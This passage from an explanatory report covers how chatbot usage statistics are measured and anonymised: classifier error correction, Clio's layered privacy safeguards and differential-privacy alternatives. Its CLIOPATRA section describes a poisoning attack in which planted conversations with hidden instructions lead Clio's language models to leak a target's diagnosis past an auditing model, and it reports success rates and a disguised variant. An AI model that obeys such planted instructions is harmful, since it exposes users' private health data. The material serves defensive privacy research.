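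None of the 24 topics is a type of harm, so the fraud ring's bank letters would count as writing. A message from someone planning suicide would probably count as "relationships and personal reflection", which made up 1.9% of messages in the 2025 study, and would appear in Signals as self-expression. OpenAI could add a label for any harm it can define, but messages with that label would usually be rare.

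### Correcting for the classifier's errors

As with the bank letters, false positives can swamp the count of a rare category. A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. Let p be the prevalence and q the share of messages that the classifier flags. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of all other messages that it correctly leaves alone. The flags then consist of the true cases it catches and the other messages it flags by mistake:

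q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose one message in 10,000 (0.01%) belongs to the category, and the classifier has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (99.9%) as the one for the bank letters. The measured rate is then about 0.109%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false. Applying the formula to 0.109% gives the true rate of 0.01%.

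The same classifier works well for a common category. If 30% of messages were about writing, it would report 27.1%, an undercount of about a tenth.

The correction works only if the provider knows the specificity very precisely. If the provider in the example believed it to be 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected figure would be 0.066%, more than six times too high. If it believed 99.85%, the formula would give a negative number. A test on 149 conversations can't measure specificity that precisely. Even if all 149 were harmless and the classifier flagged none, its false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, the provider would have to test the classifier on about 30,000 harmless conversations and find no false positives.

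Measuring sensitivity requires true cases, and a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one, so researchers usually collect extra examples of rare categories. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to people with suicidal thoughts, did this to check its automated labels against a human coder's. The researchers dropped the labels with too little agreement and noted that the agreement scores for the rest applied to a sample with many difficult cases.

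Enriching a sample can make a classifier look far better than it is. If half of a test set of 1,000 messages were true cases, the classifier in the example would produce about 450 correct flags and perhaps one false one, so almost every flag would be right, compared with 8% in real traffic. Enrichment can also make a classifier look worse. Hicke and Tomlinson drew equal numbers of conversations from each completion label, and one of the two researchers agreed with the model on only 39% of them. When they weighted each label by its frequency in the full collection, estimated agreement rose to 81%.

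A better remedy is to have people label a small random sample of the real traffic and use those labels to correct the classifier's count, as in prediction-powered inference. A blog post on the study, *how people use chatgpt*, observed that Chatterji and colleagues could not use this method because nobody was allowed to read the messages. Keeping the messages private made the study acceptable, but it meant giving up the most direct check on the figures.

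### Estimates of suicidal planning and psychosis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

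The formula shows how large the changes could be. The table below treats the two percentages as uncorrected counts and tries three invented pairs of error rates for classifying a user's whole week:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.06% (440,000 people) | Impossible (below zero) |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.16% (1.2 million) | 0.07% (530,000) |
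| 50% | 99.99% | 0.28% (2.2 million) | 0.12% (960,000) |

The true number of people with signs of suicidal planning could be less than half the published estimate or nearly twice as high, even though every classifier in the table seems accurate. The impossible entry also sets a minimum specificity for psychosis. If only 0.07% of users were flagged, the false flags can't have exceeded that share, so the specificity must have been about 99.93% or better.

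Counting users is harder than counting messages. In mid-2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and one flag is enough to count the user. If the errors were independent, the classifier would mistakenly count about 0.26% of users who sent 26 harmless messages, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. A provider can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence or by checking flagged conversations a second time. To interpret the percentage, a reader needs to know which of these the provider did and how often the final decision was wrong.

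Even a perfect classifier would measure only what people write. Some people in danger never mention it to a chatbot, and a user whose messages show signs of mania may not be ill. The estimates could help a health ministry decide whether ChatGPT's handling of such conversations deserves attention, and any row of the table is enough to justify that attention. They are a poor basis for estimating how many people are ill, or for ranking ChatGPT against a competitor that uses a different classifier.

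Changes over time are easier to measure than levels. If the error rates stay the same, false positives make up almost the same share of users in both periods, so they largely cancel out in the subtraction. The true change is then the measured change divided by (Se + Sp − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, a rise in the measured rate from 0.15% to 0.20% would mean a true rise of about 0.056 percentage points. If OpenAI had replaced the classifier between the two periods, it would need to run both versions on the same week of conversations to tell whether the users had changed.

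## Privacy by layered safeguards, and the attacks on it

OpenAI's tables contain only figures for fixed categories. Clio's results also include the names and descriptions of its clusters, and this text could repeat private information. To prevent that, Anthropic uses layered safeguards, meaning several privacy measures applied in sequence. It tests them by experiment, but they have no mathematical guarantee.

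Clio has four layers of privacy protection: privacy instructions to the summarising model, privacy instructions to the describing model, a minimum-size threshold and an auditing model. Tamkin and colleagues accepted that no single layer was perfect, but reported that the four together reduced errors to "undetectable levels" in Anthropic's own tests. They used layers because formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

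### Clio's own test

The auditing model also produced the measurements for this claim. It rates a text from 1 to 5. A text scores 1 if it could identify one person, 2 if it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 5 if it has no identifying details. Anything below 3 counts as private.

On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations as private, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. Almost every description scored 5, and a few scored 4.

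"Undetectable" therefore means that this auditor detected nothing. Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions, 607 of them harmless and 630 containing private details that the researchers had invented and inserted. It classified 98% of them correctly. This is good evidence that the auditor detects a stray name or address, but weaker evidence that it would detect several ordinary facts that together point to one person.

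The test was also small. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assumed 100 conversations per cluster, and at that size 5,000 conversations make only 50 clusters. Finding no private description among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. (A table in the same paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to about 1%.)

A larger sample would narrow this range but would still measure only ordinary use, in which nobody is trying to extract private details. Suppose each of the four layers misses one private detail in ten. If the misses are independent, one detail in 10,000 gets past all four, but if every layer misses the same details, one in ten does. Tamkin and colleagues listed such correlated failures among Clio's remaining risks, and three of the four layers are language models, which may well share weaknesses. An attacker can search for wording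 that gets past every layer, while a random sample of ordinary chats may not contain any.

A low average leak rate can also make a leaky system look safe. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of them. A program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. Only 2.8% of the planted strings (51 of 1,835) appeared in a summary, but the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one.

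Mehta then left out clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. No planted string remained, but these steps also removed 22 of the 54 clusters. The result is only limited evidence that the measures work, because the deletion program was set up to recognise the planted strings and Mehta did not test the two measures separately. The benchmark is also of little use for judging Clio, whose descriptions aren't supposed to quote anyone. It counts only exact copies as leaks, so a summary that clearly identified a person in other words would pass.

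### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA*, a March 2026 paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests the worst case. Its three researchers, from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research, attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, so they put no real user at risk.

Suppose Marta, the baker from Braga, asks Claude about an illness and mentions her age and symptoms. A neighbour who knows her age and has noticed her cough wants to find out the diagnosis. The neighbour uses several new accounts to enter conversations like the one Marta probably had. Clio may put these in the same cluster as hers, and there are enough of them for the cluster to meet the minimum-size threshold. They also contain hidden instructions that lead Clio's models to include the diagnosis in the published description. The neighbour then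 searches the published clusters for one that fits Marta. The threshold fails to hide her among many other users because nearly all the other accounts in her cluster belong to the neighbour.

For the experiment, Claude wrote 100 medical conversations based on invented patients with a range of 47 diseases. The researchers added each one in turn to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to name the disease. The researchers ran Clio on four families of models:

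| Models running Clio | Correct if the attacker must always answer | Patients for whom the attacker answers if allowed to abstain | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

An attacker who never saw Clio's output and guessed from the known facts was right 22% of the time. The table's results come from a simple text search of the descriptions. When a language model interpreted the descriptions instead, the success rates for an attacker who must always answer rose to 81%, 44%, 42% and 39%.

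When an attacker must always answer, the correct answers include both leaks and lucky guesses. With Claude models, 17 of the 34 correct answers came from Clio's descriptions, and the other 17 were guesses about the remaining 83 patients. An attacker who answers only when a description names the disease gets fewer answers but can rely on them, which is worse for the patients concerned. This attacker's perfect score with Claude rests on only 17 answers, but the attacker also made no mistakes with Gemma and LLaMA, and 56 correct answers without an error make it likely that the true precision is above 95%.

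The researchers also tested individual layers. Even before any attack, the small Claude model's summaries contained the disease for 49% of the patients. The main runs left out the auditing model, so the researchers tested it separately on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave the top score of 5 to more than half. Its reasons were that the descriptions contained no names, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms were generic. Each statement is true, but a neighbour who already knows Marta's age and cough could recognise her without her name.

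One could object that a person's disease isn't private information if the person isn't named, since Clio's instructions mention mainly names, places and contact details. The researchers replied that the protection promised in the Clio paper is much broader. They also adapted the attack to API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to an online service, and recovered them from 56 of 100 conversations. This was an easier test, because the user in each conversation had asked the model to reproduce the key exactly.

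Human reviewers might notice a description that gave a patient's age and illness. The researchers therefore designed a disguised version of the attack, whose descriptions look like ordinary requests about something else. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the disguised version gave answers for 25% of patients, all of them correct, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

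The attack weakens as the sample grows, because Clio is less likely to put the planted conversations in the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% in a sample of 1,000 conversations to 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. The answers for the two patients exposed in the largest sample were both correct, but two answers are too few to establish the attack's precision at that size, especially since guessing from five symptoms was right about 53% of the time. Anthropic's studies have used samples of 250,000 or more, where the share exposed would probably be even lower. The researchers argue that exposing even a handful of people is a serious breach.

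### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic. According to *CLIOPATRA*, the company acknowledged the risk from such attacks, commented on how feasible this one was, and listed measures it was exploring. These included better filtering of sensitive content in the summaries and descriptions, and tighter limits on who can use Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a threat model, a statement of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. It applies to the data that the company shares with outside researchers and lists four harms:

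- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about such a person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to an activity it has not made public

The attacker is an outsider who knows how Clio works, has all the published clusters, and can use any public source and the most capable AI models. An attack can succeed without naming anyone. Narrowing a cluster to 20 possible people matters little if the cluster is about swimming, but much more if it is about how to end a relationship.

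Anthropic gave an earlier version of this document to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The auditors also received the clusters from the company's pilot with outside researchers and $1,000 in Claude credit. In two weeks, they did not reidentify anyone or find any violation of the threat model.

The auditors did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description contained phrases specific to that project. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the auditors could not connect the project's use to a person, small group or organisation. The company still plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the auditors' method itself on future releases.

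The audit is better evidence than Clio's original test because it used real published data and experts were actively trying to break the protection. But it lasted only two weeks, and Anthropic's staff had already reviewed every cluster by hand and altered or removed a few. The result therefore applies to Clio combined with careful human review, and a provider that skipped the review couldn't rely on that result.

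The audit did not test *CLIOPATRA*'s method because the auditors worked from finished results and could not plant conversations in the sample. Anthropic had excluded such attacks as impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample of very heavy traffic, form a cluster above the minimum size, and get past automated and human review. Anthropic called the attack possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward".

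Anthropic also considered a malicious outside researcher, but expected its review of each study's questions and the trial runs on WildChat to expose one.

### The attackers' answer

The current version of *CLIOPATRA* responds that Anthropic overlooked a combination of these two attackers. An outside researcher knows the study's questions in advance, and could plant conversations or tip off an acquaintance who would plant them. Such a person would not face the uncertainty that Anthropic's argument partly depends on. Anthropic hopes to expand the programme, which would give more people this knowledge.

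The researchers also dispute that planting conversations in bulk is impractical. They cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company had disrupted. Anthropic attributed the largest, an attempt to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. CyberScoop reported that it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and WDEZ gave the total as more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

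This shows that an attacker with enough resources can create the necessary traffic, though not that anyone would do so to learn a stranger's diagnosis. Suppose Anthropic samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. To get about 50 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would have to enter about 20,000, far fewer than the Alibaba-linked operators managed in a day. But Marta's conversation has only a one-in-400 chance of selection, and the attacker can't improve those odds.

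An attacker who doesn't know the minimum size or the sampling rate also has to plant extra conversations, which reduces the chance of success. With Claude models and 1,000 planted conversations in a sample of 100,000, 9% of the targets still fell into the planted cluster. However, the describing model reads only about 50 of the cluster's summaries, so it would see the target's summary about one time in 20.

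Random sampling, then, probably protects most users from this attack better than the instructions or the auditing model do. It does not protect people whose conversations are in the sample. An attacker with hundreds of possible targets might expose one of them, but the researchers have not tested attacks on many people at once.

Regular reporting to a regulator could weaken these defences. If a provider answered the same questions every quarter, an attacker would know the questions and roughly when to plant conversations. If it analysed all its traffic instead of a sample, Marta's conversation would always be included. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping its sampling dates secret, by publishing no free text, or by adding a mathematical guarantee, as Google's Urania does.

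Fixed categories remove the describing model, which is the part of Clio that this attack exploits, but they may still be open to other attacks. For example, OpenAI withholds some figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. *CLIOPATRA* suggests that planted accounts could push a small group over such a limit, though the researchers have not tried this.

### Whether the results are anonymous

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a provider has considerable freedom in using its reports if they qualify as anonymous. The law still covers the process of making data anonymous, which in Clio's case includes reading the conversations.

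The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on how to apply this law, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The draft sets three criteria. No Record Isolation means the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. No Linkage, as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises it, means nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person. No Inference means nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

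Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but somebody has to examine whether a person could be identified as a result. Anthropic adopted these criteria for its own releases.

Clio's clusters normally meet No Record Isolation because they contain no separate entry for each person, but Anthropic describes an exception. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70% and medium frustration in 29%, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. This isolates a conversation without revealing who wrote it, so the cluster would probably pass the further examination. The auditors' link to the open-source project doesn't violate No Linkage, since the project is not a person.

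The No Inference criterion is harder to satisfy. The EDPB suggests checking whether a conclusion depends on a person's data by comparing the results with and without that person's records. In a successful *CLIOPATRA* attack, the diagnosis appears in the description only if Marta's conversation is in the cluster, so the conclusion depends on her data.

The attacker's certainty also matters. In one of the EDPB's examples, an analyst infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but does not violate the criterion, because only one inference is right and the analyst can't tell which. By contrast, an attacker who answers only when a description names the disease knows which answers to trust.

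A low average success rate doesn't show that a dataset is anonymous, because the protection must work for everyone in it. The risk to each person may be above zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The EDPB considers only methods that somebody is reasonably likely to use, which can exclude those that take disproportionate time, money and labour. This supports Anthropic's argument that planting conversations is very difficult, but its argument that the reward is too small is weaker. The EDPB allows a comparison of costs and benefits but cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. It also notes that AI agents are making reidentification cheaper.

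The same report can be anonymous for one reader and not for another. If a reader has a legal way to obtain additional information, the EDPB assumes the reader is likely to use it. A table that is anonymous for the general public might therefore be personal data for a regulator that can order the provider to hand over account records. A provider that sends a government more detailed tables than it publishes would have to assess those tables separately.

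These rules may still change. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) noted that the EU was also negotiating changes to its data protection law that concerned the definition of personal data.

### Harm to groups when nobody is identified

A report can meet all three criteria and still harm people, though the EDPB does protect members of very small groups. In another of its examples, a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's attitude to mistakes above 3 out of 5. The manager then knows that every member is critical, so the result counts as information about each of them. Anthropic's threat model covers similar cases, such as a sensitive fact about one recognisable local congregation.

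Larger groups have no such protection. Suppose a report showed that conversations in a minority language were five times as likely as others to concern asylum claims. If 50,000 people in a country speak the language, nobody could tell which of them had asked about asylum. Officials could still start checking the papers of everyone who speaks it, including people who have never used a chatbot.

The EDPB would not treat this as a violation, because the suspicion about any one speaker comes from a general pattern. It reasons the same way about a bank that uses old loan records to judge a new applicant who isn't in them. Anthropic likewise excludes conclusions about large populations from its list of privacy harms, reasoning that such patterns are what researchers study. It points out that learning some Claude users are job hunting exposes none of them. That is true of job hunting, but the argument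 is less convincing for a group that already faces hostility.

Raising the minimum-size threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a pattern in a larger group is more reliable. The important decisions are which breakdowns to calculate and who receives them. In 2024 Clio did not support analysis by geography, which ruled out many comparisons of this kind, but Anthropic's 2026 report on Australia gave figures for individual states and territories. The company believes each study's design and approval should address risks to groups, but in its pilot it approved the studies itself.

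Mehta also raised the concern that people may avoid asking chatbots about domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work if they fear that their questions will appear in published statistics, even anonymously. Mehta did not measure this effect. If it is real, it would also bias the statistics, because the people with the most to fear would be missing from them.

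## Privacy by mathematical guarantee

Clio protects privacy partly by instructing language models to omit private details, but nobody can prove that a model will always follow those instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one conversation's data can change the probability of any published result. The provider enforces the limit by adding random noise to its figures. The limit holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions or an attacker already knows every other conversation in the sample.

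### One noisy count

Let M be the program that turns conversations into a report. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, since e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 22,000 when it is 10.

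Suppose a provider wants to publish the size of Marta's cluster, which contains 141 conversations about letters to landlords. A neighbour who knows about the other 140 could tell from the exact count whether Marta's is there too. So the provider adds Laplace noise to the count, a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive and has an average size of 1/ε.

With an epsilon of 1, the noise stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time. The chance of publishing 141 or more is 50% if Marta's conversation is in the cluster and about 18% if it isn't. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, the most the definition allows. If the neighbour was 50% sure beforehand that her conversation was in the cluster, the published figure could make them at most 73% sure. An epsilon of 0.1 would lower that maximum to about 52%, but the noise would then stay within 30 of zero, rather than 3, 95% of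 the time. An epsilon of 10 would let the neighbour become 99.995% sure.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count. An error of 30 changes a count of 141 by about 21%, but a count of 30,000 by only 0.1%. A large provider can therefore give strong protection and still publish accurate figures for common uses, but this is difficult for rare uses.

### What several figures cost together

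An attacker who sees two noisy figures about the same conversations can combine them and cancel some of the noise. Under the rule of composition, the figures' epsilons add up, and so do their deltas. Ten counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 1. Researchers call this total the privacy budget, because every further figure uses up some of it. The epsilons don't add up for counts of separate groups. If each conversation belongs to only one cluster, it can affect only one cluster's size, so publishing all the sizes uses no more of the budget than publishing one.

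The other important property is that post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Once the noisy figures exist, anyone can round them, rank them or have a language model write them up, provided nobody goes back to the conversations. Even a model that ignores all its instructions can't reveal more than the noisy figures contain.

### Protecting a conversation or a person

The guarantees above protect a single conversation. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts* reports that guarantees in other deployments most often cover a whole person, while Apple's covers what one person submits in one day.

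The difference between protecting each conversation and protecting each person matters for anyone who returns to the same subject. If Marta discusses her illness in 30 conversations, an epsilon of 1 for each conversation amounts to an epsilon of 30 for Marta, which raises the bound e^epsilon to about ten trillion. Regular reporting increases the total further. A conversation falls into only one quarter, but a person may use the service in all four, so that person's total epsilon can be four times as high after four quarterly reports as after one.

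To protect people's privacy, a provider has to either add enough noise to hide its heaviest user or limit how much any user counts. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) takes the second approach. It adds up everything a user contributed and, if the total exceeds a fixed bound B, scales it down to B. The noise then only has to hide a contribution of at most B, however many conversations the user had.

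In the earlier example, 90 people ask one factual question each and ten role-players send 40 messages each. With B set to 40, every message counts in full, but at an epsilon of 1 the noise can reach about 120 either way, which is more than the 90 factual questions. With B set to 1, the noise stays within about 3, but the share of role-play falls from 82% to 10%. A regulator would have to decide whether it wants role-play's share of messages (82%) or its share of people (10%).

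### How Urania writes a report

In June 2025, Google researchers presented Urania, a system designed to produce the same kind of report as Clio, but with a guarantee covering every published word (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *URANIA*, 2025). Like Clio, it first summarises each conversation and embeds the summary.

The clustering algorithm then adds noise as it computes the cluster centres. It returns only the centres, because a list of which conversations belong to which cluster would reveal information about individuals. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre internally. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and removes clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

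For each remaining cluster, Urania takes a sample of conversations, and a model assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Marta's might get "legal documents" and "writing assistance". The limit of five makes the guarantee possible because, whichever keywords the model picks, removing Marta's conversation can change at most five keyword counts by one each. The researchers therefore know how much noise will hide the change. Urania adds that noise to the counts, then keeps the most frequent keywords.

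Finally, a model writes a name and a two-sentence description for the cluster. It receives only the keywords, not the conversations, so this step is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. Because of the noise, an empty cluster can pass the threshold by chance. Urania then gives it random keywords, and the report describes a use of the chatbot that never happened.

The keyword list also needs protection, because a word that only one person used could identify that person. Liu and colleagues tried lists drawn from the private conversations, keeping only words that appeared in enough of them. They also tried a list drawn from WildChat, which is already public and so uses none of the privacy budget.

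### What the guarantee cost in detail

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio that they built themselves, running both on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They spent most of the budget on the cluster centres and the keyword counts, plus 1 on the cluster sizes and 1 on the keyword list:

| Centres + keyword counts + sizes + list = total epsilon | Simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found | Comparisons in which a model preferred Urania's summary |
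|---|---|---|
| 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 8% | 64% |

Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics, so the noise caused most of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the first row to 300 in the last. Between the first two rows, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, while topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the noisy clustering was systematically losing certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. For a regulator, this would be worse than a random loss, because the missing topics may have something in common.

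The surviving descriptions were also vaguer. One user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the word "Russian" was not on the list.

The model judges' preference for Urania stayed between 62% and 69% even though nine-tenths of the topics disappeared, so it can't reflect coverage. When a judge scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5, which means the judges were choosing between two poor descriptions. Liu and colleagues thought people might notice the lost detail better than a model would.

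Even the strictest row offers little formal protection. With an epsilon of 5, the neighbour who began with even odds could become 99.3% sure.

The researchers also tried a simple attack. In half of 200 runs, they put one medical conversation among about a hundred on everyday subjects, then checked whether the published summaries resembled it closely enough to reveal its presence. The attack's area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the simplified Clio. With only 200 runs, that gap could easily be chance. The test also used an epsilon of 21, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than a billion. The guarantee is nearly empty at that level, so any protection Urania gave in this test came from its use of broad keywords.

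### Getting more from the same budget

Later designs lose less. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) leaves out embeddings and noisy clustering. Instead, a model proposes topics from a noisy list of common keywords, sorts the conversations into them, and repeats the process within each topic. With a small privacy budget, the list has fewer keywords and the topics become broader, whereas Urania's clusters become partly random.

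The researchers tested CALLIOPE and Urania at epsilons from 0.1 to 10. Given five cluster descriptions and some conversations from one of the clusters, a model picked the right description more often with CALLIOPE's output than with Urania's. On about a million short requests, CALLIOPE cost roughly $175, compared with $40 for Urania. If no keywords survive, the model guesses topics from its general knowledge, so only the noisy counts beside the headings come from the data.

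Regulators usually have particular questions, and *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well private reports answer them by having a model answer questions about a collection of conversations using only each system's published output. On WildChat, with an epsilon of 1, the model answered 6% of the questions correctly from Urania's output and 63% from SHIP's. Raising the epsilon to 10 increased Urania's score on WildChat only to 7%, so the form of its report limited the answers there more than the noise did. On a synthetic collection, the same change raised Urania's score from 3% to 23%.

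SHIP does better because it receives the questions first. It works out which attributes they require, such as the user's task and the subject, and builds categories for each. It then publishes an artificial table that roughly preserves how often each task occurs with each subject, though no row belongs to a real conversation. The comparison may favour SHIP, since the researchers arranged the correct answers in three levels of categories, as SHIP does. SHIP did badly at tracing the order of topics in long conversations, because each long sequence is rare even if every topic in it is common.

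Razeghi's semantic plans, published in September 2026, also use concepts chosen in advance from public or separate data. Each text contributes to a few concepts, with weights that add up to at most 1. The system sums each concept's weights, adds noise, and publishes the leading concepts with their noisy totals. Because the concepts stay the same, a regulator could compare one quarter with the next. Such comparisons are unreliable when an algorithm forms new clusters each time.

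Razeghi also noted that a private summary can still be false. A model writing from noisy figures might reverse a comparison or mention a concept that isn't there, and the privacy guarantee would still hold. In this system, a program checks each draft against the published figures and uses a fixed template if every draft fails. The main tests used consumer complaints and reviews, with an epsilon of 1. When Razeghi protected whole reviewers on Amazon and Yelp, with B set to 1, two of the three versions kept nearly all the important content. Chatbot users may be harder to protect this way, since many probably write far more messages than reviewers write reviews.

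### Two reports on real use

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania to requests for images from Google's Nano Banana models. The study covered 2.1 million conversations from the first quarter of 2026, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero. Including any one conversation could therefore change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

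Random sampling helps to make such a low figure possible. If each conversation has a probability s of entering the sample, and the analysis of the sample has an epsilon of ε₀, the epsilon for the whole is:

ε = ln(1 + s × (e^ε₀ − 1))

For example, an analysis with an epsilon of 1.6 on a sample of one conversation in 100 has an overall epsilon of just under 0.04. The lower figure applies only while the attacker doesn't know which conversations were in the sample.

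The published clusters are surprisingly specific, and include "Polaroid-Style Photos with White Curtain Background" and "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". The roughly 800 clusters contained about 2,500 conversations each on average, compared with about 150 in the simplified Clio of 2025, so the noise had much less effect on each. The researchers also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They asked yes-or-no questions about each conversation and found, for instance, that nearly 80% of those in the social and viral clusters involved people.

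A regulator would learn little about misuse from the study. Its five categories were social sharing, marketing, education, product images and architecture, and the researchers removed conversations that fitted none of them. They analysed only the text of requests. In their example, someone uploads photos of a dog and a world leader and writes "make this look like this", which reveals almost nothing about the resulting picture. They also could not read conversations to check the labels, or tell whether several conversations came from the same user.

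OpenAI adds noise to its Signals tables too. For the first version, it disclosed an ε of 2 and a δ of 1/N, where N is a number of messages. This privacy budget covers 24 sets of figures together. One message can appear in at most 21 of them, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so the noise has to hide a combined effect of √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87.

That is not much noise for a sample of 100,000 messages a month. If δ were one in 100,000, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14 messages, and OpenAI reduces it further to account for sampling. The count for a topic with 8,000 messages would barely change, and the classifier's mistakes would matter far more. An activity with ten messages would be indistinguishable from the noise, and OpenAI merges rare work activities into one "other" category.

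The guarantee in OpenAI's data dictionary covers one message. OpenAI's methodology page from the same month makes a stronger claim, that the noise protects "any single individual (or small group)". In practice, sampling provides much of that extra protection. At mid-2025 volumes, a typical user sent about 110 messages a month, and the chance that at least one was sampled was roughly one in 7,000. Someone who sent thousands of messages would have less protection.

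The disclosed figures differ widely, and so do the things they protect:

| Test or report | What the guarantee protects | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Urania, comparison with simplified Clio | One conversation | 5 to 17 |
| CALLIOPE, tests | One document | 0.1 to 10 |
| SHIP, question-answering tests | One record | 1 to 10 |
| Semantic plans, main tests | One complaint or review | 1 |
| Signals, first version | One message | 2 |
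| Image-generation study | One conversation | At most 0.04 |
| Clio | No mathematical guarantee | None |

### What a regulator gains and gives up

With a small epsilon, the guarantee limits what any attack can learn from the report, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It also limits the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because planted conversations can't make the report depend much more on Marta's. Even a regulator that holds account records can learn only a limited amount about one conversation from the report. The European Data Protection Board suggests checking whether results differ with and without a person's records. This closely resembles the definition of differential privacy, but only a guarantee that covers all of a user's conversations fully matches the Board's check.

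A regulator could also specify a maximum epsilon and delta for a named unit over a stated period. "Four reports a year with a combined epsilon of 1 per user" is a testable requirement, while "adequate anonymisation" is open to argument. The provider would still have to show that its software added the noise, for example through attested computation. The guarantee covers only what leaves the system, not the conversations that the provider stores. It also doesn't prevent harm to a large group, because noise that hides one person barely alters a pattern among 50,000 people.

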